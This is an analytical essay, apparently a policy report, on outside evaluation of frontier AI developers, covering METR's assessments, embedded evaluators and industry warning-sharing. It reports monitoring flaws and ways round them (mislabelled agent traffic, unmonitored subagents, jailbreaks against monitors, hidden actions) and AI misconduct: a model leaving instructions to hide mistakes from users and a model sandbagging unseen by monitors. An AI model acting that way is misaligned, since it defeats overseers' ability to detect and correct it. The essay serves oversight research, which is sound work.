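A review of one company's report can't show whether the whole industry faces the same danger. METR (2025) planned to assess each developer as an organisation, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results in public reports on the industry. The first of these, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its progress was changing. METR combined this with its own tests of public models and with the results of a separate exercise in which it tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring.

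METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report. Their agreements gave them no right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made small edits in response to their comments. METR had more editorial freedom than in its previous evaluations for developers.

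METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but that they did not have the means to make one very robust against attempts to find it and shut it down. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop in the following months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

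METR separated its private reports from the public one and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a reader of the public report learns that the industry has a problem but not which company has the weakest monitoring. The companies could also remove or anonymise information without METR mentioning it, unless METR considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. This kind of arrangement is useful for warning the public about a shared risk, but it puts much less pressure on the company that most needs to improve.

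### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

For its next large assessment, METR studied one company in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. This work was separate from that of METR's embedded team there. Such acceleration matters because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready.

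METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The team disagreed, though most of the staff involved accepted this estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

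The most visible evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

An evaluator limited to public models would have underestimated the change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data covered three recent unreleased models, whose training had finished between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, because METR's figure included newer models.

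METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain and that other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that the models mostly worked as assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

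In informal Slack polls, staff gave much higher estimates, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI does half the work on a new model 12 times faster, but the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before, a project that took 100 days would take about 54, which is less than twice as fast.

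Other researchers had already objected to Anthropic's use of such polls. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, and to say so if it didn't think the answers meant much. The objection resembles METR's complaint about the survey in the February report.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress within 12 months, such as a lack of computing power, data or new algorithms, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It was not confident about this either, because its understanding had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

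### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table listing, as far as it was allowed, the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

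METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. The public version leaves out even the detailed description of the data, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of it. METR saw internal benchmark scores, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, computing and staffing figures, the company's spending on AI agents, and its analyses of the speed-up. METR also conducted about 15 interviews on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive matters.

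| Conclusion | METR's estimate | What the public can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores are rising faster | 1.9 times the earlier rate | The scores, including those of unreleased models, and the method |
| Overall progress on well-specified tasks is faster | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | The index and some staff testimony; most of the strongest evidence is missing |
| AI is the main cause | About 80% of the acceleration | The timing and some interviews; most of the reasoning is missing |
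| No major bottleneck is in sight for 12 months | Low confidence | Little beyond the conclusion, since Anthropic redacted the analysis |

The index alone is not conclusive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Part of the acceleration may reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals. However, 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that almost every version of the analysis gave a figure near two.

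The philosopher Toby Ord raised a stronger objection. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Apart from that jump, the trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply may well be right, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check it.

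Even with better disclosure, errors in both directions would still be possible. The index measures tasks that are easy to grade, so it could exaggerate progress on ordinary, messier work. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. But index scores have sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and some of the growth rates METR examined had recently increased further.

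Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day of publication. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

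The roadmap argument is a reasonable case against publishing the details, since an account of which methods worked would help rivals, some of whom may be less careful than Anthropic. But it is a poor reason to use only one reviewer. Anthropic could show the full report to a government AI institute or a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms, and publish only whether they agreed with METR. thezvi goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena the company.

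Until someone does this, a reader can be fairly confident that Anthropic's models improved faster on measurable tasks after October 2025, and that METR sincerely believes AI is the main cause. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already thought. The figure of 80% and the apparent lack of bottlenecks deserve much less confidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

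METR saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, so the redactions limit what readers can check more than what METR could conclude. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant material even from METR because it considered the material too sensitive, which is potentially a bigger problem.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

The same work let METR check a claim in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version of the report acknowledged that AI had sped up research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research, which 80,000 Hours describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic planned to have much stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reached that threshold.

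Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

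In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the larger assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arises. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report overall understated the acceleration.

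METR could hardly have found this fault without the private version. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible if judged only by the central estimate, but it was misleading because it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company felt. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error gives almost no indication of whether the true figure is above or below two. For thresholds like this, a reviewer should ask for the company's full range of estimates and compare the range, not the central figure, with the published wording.

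The definition of the threshold matters as well. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

A company that counted only AI's contribution could therefore accept METR's central estimates and still conclude that it was below the threshold. Total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate before AI's contribution alone amounted to a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

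How much a reviewer learns still depends on the terms of each engagement. Two weeks before the November reports, METR published a review of another section of the August report, on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers working on those terms could find a bad inference, but they would have been much less likely to discover that the underlying figures were wrong.

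McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy. 80,000 Hours reports that the company has since said, in a filing for its stock market debut, that it has crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. According to the same account, Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do.

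## Placing evaluators inside the company

METR caught the misleading figure in Anthropic's August risk report because it could read the private version. But Anthropic wrote that version too, and a reviewer who works only from documents can miss whatever the writers overlooked. An evaluator embedded in the company can investigate directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving embedded evaluators roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers.

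### What evaluators can see from inside

The best evidence for placing evaluators inside the company comes from a three-week pilot in March 2026, in which one METR employee attacked part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The system covered only traffic that it recognised as coming from Claude Code. METR found that changing a single setting on the agent's computer mislabelled the traffic and made monitoring much less likely. The system also missed all the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent launches to handle parts of a task. Simple jailbreaks worked against the monitors even when METR warned them about the attack.

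METR said the labelling flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing Claude from outside could not have found it, because it wasn't in the model. A document reviewer would probably have missed it too, since the documents would describe how the engineers believed the monitoring worked. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within 24 hours after METR found it.

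An evaluator can miss a gap like this even when the figures are accurate. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported missing less than 0.1% of traffic in its monitoring. However, its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. A tiny unmonitored share can contain the most dangerous activity, so an evaluator needs to know what went unmonitored as well as how much.

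Training records can show problems that are no longer visible by the time a company releases a model. Signs of scheming may increase during training and then vanish because the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. During one phase of o3's training, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. With saved checkpoints and training data, an evaluator can find when such a change began and look for its cause. Evaluators can also use the records to find mistakes in the training setup. Anthropic disclosed that, because of a technical error, rewards in 8% of training episodes depended partly on a model's private reasoning. That could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, making it less useful for detecting problems.

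Incident logs show what the company did after an alarm. A monitor may correctly flag a harmful action, but a later filter may discard the flag before anyone reads it. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated how its system summarises flags or how people review them. An evaluator could randomly sample old flags and check how many reached a person, how long that took and whether the person made the right decision. METR's account of its pilot doesn't mention such a check, so it would be a good addition to the next pilot.

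Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which safeguard they trust least. Evaluators who sit in on meetings can see whether release decisions follow the official procedure. But people may censor themselves when an evaluator is in the room, or move sensitive discussions somewhere the evaluator can't see. Evaluators should therefore compare what staff tell them with the logs.

Working on site can also make deep access safer, because no login details have to leave the building. But evaluators can use an API to measure what a finished model can do. Because evaluators are scarce, it would be wasteful to fly them in for that.

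### Resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently, as inspectors do in several other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners inside American banks with assets above $500 billion.

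The case for permanent presence is even stronger in AI in one respect, because developers constantly change their internal models, tools and permissions. A pilot at OpenAI shows how quickly findings can go out of date. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they assessed the system as it was on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. The public learned of the results on 22 October, three months later.

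A permanent team can check that a fix still works after the next change, and it can start investigating an incident without first negotiating a contract. Where there aren't enough evaluators for a permanent team, Charnock and colleagues suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after a serious incident or a major change. They also discuss surprise visits, which nuclear and food inspectors use, but these are hard to arrange if each visitor needs vetting and a company laptop.

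Embedded evaluators have much less power than bank and nuclear inspectors. Those inspectors have legal authority, and the company can't ask them to leave. American slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, but an AI developer can continue a training run after an embedded evaluator leaves.

Evaluators therefore need a route to someone who can stop one. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report first to a named senior employee who is accountable for the response, and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body as a last resort, but expect companies to resist this while participation is voluntary. METR's public report on its Anthropic pilot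 describes no such procedure. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug quickly, but METR apparently had no agreed next step if Anthropic had refused.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluation. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

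"Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of Amodei's categories, because a developer could apply it to almost any detail of how it trains a model. METR carried out its November assessment of research speed under a separate agreement, and Anthropic's redactions to it show how much a company can remove on those grounds while leaving the conclusions intact.

Six days after the pledges, researchers published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Besides calling for independence, the signatories asked each company to host several organisations with different expertise and to let evaluators say publicly where they disagree with one another and with its staff. Publishing these disagreements would be particularly useful to readers, because a single agreed report can hide a serious dispute. The signatories also wanted evaluators to be open about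 their methods, access and the terms they had accepted.

The negotiations over those terms were difficult. In October, Reuters reported in a story carried by NDTV that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

### Anthropic's three tiers

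Anthropic announced the result on 15 October. It is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report.
- In the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly.
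- In the third, evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in the second. METR's team of six is in this tier.

METR's team can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

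Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work with its rivals. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This exception could become important because monitoring often relies on a model's written reasoning, and a new architecture might give the model more control over what it writes. An evaluator who doesn't know that the architecture has changed may keep trusting the written reasoning after it has become less reliable.

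Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted. METR has promised to describe the limits of its work in its reports.

It is reasonable to give new evaluators less access until they have shown that they can protect secrets. But there is no good reason to let Anthropic veto their reports, since it could control leaks through redactions at this stage too. An evaluator that hopes for more access also has a reason to write a first report that Anthropic will like. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. It should announce beforehand what SecureBio has to demonstrate, and base the decision on security and accuracy.

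### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, and divided the work among four organisations:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of the monitoring system.
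- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI carries out after the main stage of training.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's first task is probably the most likely to uncover something unexpected. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire may be less independent than the others. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The offer doesn't prove bias, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know about it.

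The summer pilot had already shown that such access could be productive. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to work under escort on OpenAI's devices. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to bypass security limits and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

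The terms of that pilot were poor for everyone outside the company. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information even from the summary, and The Straits Times reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Apollo's terms are better because Apollo can at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

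### How Apollo could test its four claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the announcement, proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. At OpenAI, six people will spend four months on four such claims and publish two reports. The first will cover the incentives that training creates, and the second will cover tests, internal use and detection.

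The first claim is that training did not encourage subversion. To check this, Apollo could take a random sample of training tasks and try to earn the reward by cheating. If cheating works, the model may have learned to do it. Apollo could then test a series of checkpoints for any tendency that rises and suddenly drops. The sample of tasks must be random because OpenAI could otherwise leave out its worst tasks, even unintentionally.

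OpenAI already has some reason for concern about its models. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users.

The second claim is that strong tests don't bring out subversion. A clean result is weak evidence for this unless the tests would catch a model that does misbehave. Charnock and colleagues describe a warning from Anthropic, whose automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model called Hacker-Opus. But in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the model was strongly inclined to take part. Apollo should therefore try its tests on a model known to misbehave before relying on them.

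The third claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and the fourth is that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo should test the fourth claim first, because a lack of alarms means little if the alarms don't work. METR found that monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average when they couldn't read a model's reasoning, and 80% when they could. If a model makes one attempt, the chance that a monitor misses it is therefore 48% without the reasoning and 20% with it. If the model makes five independent attempts, the chance that the monitor misses all five is:

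without reasoning: 0.48^5 ≈ 2.5%

with reasoning: 0.2^5 ≈ 0.03%

On those figures, a long period without alerts from either monitor would be reassuring evidence that a model doesn't misbehave often, but much weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a single good opportunity. Real attempts also aren't independent, since a model that finds a way past the monitor can use it every time. The catch rate may also fall with the next model. OpenAI found that Astra, when prompted, could deliberately underperform on tests without alerting even monitors designed to catch this. Apollo should therefore name the models it tested when stating its conclusion about detection.

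According to The Geek, OpenAI can limit Apollo's access for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property. But Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess.

### What staff say and what Apollo may publish

Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can also ask to speak to people OpenAI has not approved.

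Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer mentions that the monitors were off for a weekend in August. Apollo could look for a gap in the logs and publish the finding if it found one. If the logs were incomplete, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the outage, correct the date or refuse. If it refused, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant to detection, but readers wouldn't learn what the engineer had said.

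Attestation is reasonable because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits the company more firmly than a casual remark. But the procedure gives OpenAI a say over the evidence it otherwise controls least. It could also expose the source. If only three engineers knew about the outage, OpenAI would know roughly who had talked from a request to confirm it. Evaluators should look for written evidence first and then send their requests in batches, so that no single request points to a particular conversation.

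### The arrangements compared

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published proposals for embedded evaluation. According to NDTV's summary, they call for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. The table compares the proposals with the terms METR got at Anthropic and Apollo got at OpenAI.

| | METR's proposals | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
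|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Private interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | Timely | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports; statements by staff need attestation or independent evidence |
| Redactions | Evaluators are open about them | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can challenge redactions publicly | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
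| Limits on access | Evaluators are open about them | No customer data, privileged material or architecture; METR will describe the limits | Selected material, with limits for security, technical or property reasons; Apollo will list what it could not assess |

METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better on access to staff than Apollo's at OpenAI. The two agreements are closer on redactions than the companies' reputations might suggest, and both will depend on how broadly the developer interprets confidentiality. It would also be unfair to compare the companies only by their most generous agreements, because SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish anything and is worse off on that point than Apollo.

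### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics compare OpenAI's terms with Altman's own statements. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She found it absurd to call someone an employee if they had no access to Slack and could discuss the company's work only with pre-approved colleagues. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for much less, and did not mention the September pledge.

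Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurance at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims. According to ITPro, OpenAI calls the November agreements a first phase.

Apollo is right about its first claim, because checkpoints and training data are more useful than a Slack account, and few outsiders have ever had them. But the critics are right about the promise. An employee can come across a problem that nobody assigned them to look for, while an assessor with a fixed list of materials and contacts mostly finds problems where OpenAI expected them. OpenAI could fix much of this without opening all of Slack, by letting assessors search the channels where staff discuss training and monitoring, and letting any employee speak to them privately about safety.

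### What staff need to know before evaluators arrive

Placing evaluators inside the company helps only if employees know what they are allowed to tell the evaluators. Employees have signed confidentiality agreements, and most have never met an outsider who was entitled to hear about an unreleased model. An engineer who has seen a monitor fail may have only a moment to decide whether to mention it. The evaluators will miss the problem if she stays silent because she wrongly thinks she can't discuss it. But she could lose her job if she shares something she honestly but mistakenly thought was allowed, and her colleagues would then learn to keep quiet.

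Anthropic's approach is easier to follow, because staff can treat the evaluators as colleagues except on a short list of subjects. OpenAI instead has a list of approved people, so everyone else has to work out whether even a casual answer counts as a substantive conversation. This gives OpenAI more control over leaks, but it relies on the employees least likely to know the rules to apply them.

Before the evaluators arrive, the company should send all staff a short written notice that covers:

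- who the evaluators are, what they are examining and how to reach them
- which subjects staff may discuss freely and which need permission, with examples
- whether managers will learn who spoke to the evaluators, and whether the evaluators may quote what they hear
- whom to ask in case of doubt, ideally someone outside the team under assessment
- a promise that nobody will suffer for a good-faith mistake about these rules
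- a reminder that the rules do not affect anyone's legal right to blow the whistle.

The evaluators should receive the same notice, so they can avoid leading someone into a breach. Charnock and colleagues also want whistleblowing protection for the evaluators against retaliation by the developer or their own employer. This is sensible, because a small evaluation organization that depends on a developer's goodwill might also want its employees to stay quiet.

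### Rules for redaction and publication

A developer needs some right to redact, or it will never let evaluators see anything worth hiding. The rule should be that the company can remove the secret but not the finding. Suppose a draft states that a monitor missed 31 of 100 planted attacks because it ignores very large files. Until the company has repaired the monitor, the reason would be useful to an attacker, so the company can fairly remove it. The number should stay. The published version might read:

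> The monitor missed 31 of 100 planted attacks. The developer removed our explanation of the cause for security reasons. We consider the removal justified, and it does not affect our conclusion.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators always state whether redactions are material to their conclusions. If they are, the evaluator should also be able to say how much less confidence a reader can have without the missing evidence.

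The contract should set a deadline for the company's review too. Without one, the company could delay a report until few people care about its findings, which is close to a veto. Two weeks should be enough to correct errors and propose redactions, after which the evaluator could publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. They also want the developer to publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects the rest.

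Some developers may want an exit clause that lets them block publication. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a clause could persuade reluctant companies to take part. It might be acceptable for a first experiment if the evaluator can still disclose that the review took place, when, and why. But a company that keeps the clause shouldn't cite the arrangement as evidence that its models are safe, because the public would see only the reports it was willing to release.

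### Capture, overload and leaks

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to see its risks as its staff do. They eat with the people whose work they examine, and may hope to work there one day. This kind of capture doesn't require dishonesty. An evaluator who has heard ten good engineers explain why a weakness is harmless may stop asking about it, and the company then loses the fresh view it wanted from an outsider.

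Other industries respond with rotation and waiting periods. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Nuclear inspectors rotate between sites. Both measures are hard to sustain in a field with only a few hundred specialists, since each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. An easier safeguard, which Charnock et al. also suggest, is to have the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer regularly review the findings. These reviewers need enough access to challenge the embedded team's reasoning, and METR's information barrier around its Anthropic team could make that difficult.

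Overloading the evaluators is probably the more immediate problem. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Others quoted in the article are more enthusiastic, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

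An evaluator doesn't need to read everything, though Krell's arithmetic is hard to dispute. Suppose a company has a million agent transcripts and the team reads 300 chosen at random. If it finds no sabotage, it can say with 95% confidence that sabotage occurs in no more than about 1% of them, by the same calculation as for clean test runs. Six people could manage that much reading, and it would rule out routine sabotage. It would not rule out rare sabotage, because 1% of a million is 10,000 transcripts. A small team should combine random samples with a close search of the riskiest activity, such as agents that can reach model weights or start training runs. It should also refuse to give an opinion on anything it didn't cover.

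Developers worry most about leaks. Evaluators on site may overhear conversations or see screens unrelated to their work, and they may later join a rival. A waiting period before they can join one would reduce that risk. Attackers may also target the evaluator's own systems. Those who probed METR's systems in May 2026 tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. Keeping the work on the developer's devices, as OpenAI did in the summer, avoids much of this risk. But it also lets the developer see what the evaluators are reading, so only a security team that doesn't report to the managers under assessment should have access to records of that activity.

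Courts can order the disclosure of confidential records, however well they are secured. A federal judge once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. California is already suing OpenAI, and the state's lawyers might want to see what evaluators wrote down while working there. A developer and an evaluator should agree in advance that the evaluator will give notice of any legal demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep the sensitive parts confidential. This is better than telling evaluators less, which would defeat the purpose of placing them inside the company.

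## Sharing warnings between developers

An evaluator embedded in one company may find a danger that also threatens the company's rivals, but a confidentiality agreement will usually stop the evaluator from telling them. The company has to warn them instead. Six large developers have had an agreement for sharing such warnings since March 2025. They have used it, but outsiders can't tell how often or how well, and each company has reasons to keep its most important warnings to itself.

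### What only a rival can know

Developers can test each other's public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but they can't see each other's logs, users or unreleased models. A company that finds a jailbreak therefore needs its rivals to tell it whether the technique also works on their unreleased models and whether attackers have tried it on their public ones.

Attackers also use models from more than one company. Someone planning a cyberattack might ask one model to map a network, another to write the code and a third to disguise it. Each company would see a fairly ordinary request. If one company became suspicious and closed the account, the attacker could carry on with the other two.

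A new dangerous capability may also appear at one company first. If an unreleased model can guide a novice through growing a virus, rival models may be able to do the same within months. An early warning would give the other companies time to write tests and build filters.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all of them signed a voluntary agreement after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope. It covers three categories of information:

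| Category | Examples | What a recipient could do |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways past a model's safeguards | Try the attack on its own models and repair them |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave | Search its logs and close accounts |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to CBRN weapons, offensive hacking or autonomous action | Test its next model for the same ability |

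Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including evaluating models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company may even generate training data from a warning, but only to close a known safety gap.

The Forum's announcements suggest roughly how a report travels, though they don't give a step-by-step procedure. If a researcher at one company found a new jailbreak, the company would check that it fit one of the categories and remove anything about prices or product plans. It would then send the report through the Forum's confidential channel to the teams at other companies that work on the same risk. Those teams would try the jailbreak on their own models and fix what they could. While preparing the agreement,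 the Forum tested a simpler version of this process by helping to notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information covered by their agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biological and cyber prompts whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

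These accounts don't give the number of warnings or describe any specific improvement. The six companies might exchange a warning every week or a handful a year, and one company might be sending most of them. Outsiders also can't tell whether any company withheld something serious. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, it remained unclear when Amazon had first told Anthropic of its finding, although both belong to the Forum. Amazon may have warned Anthropic promptly, so this doesn't show that the agreement failed. But the Forum could settle many such doubts, without helping attackers, by publishing the number of warnings in each category, the typical delay between discovery and notification, and the share of warnings that led to a fix.

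### Attempts to copy models

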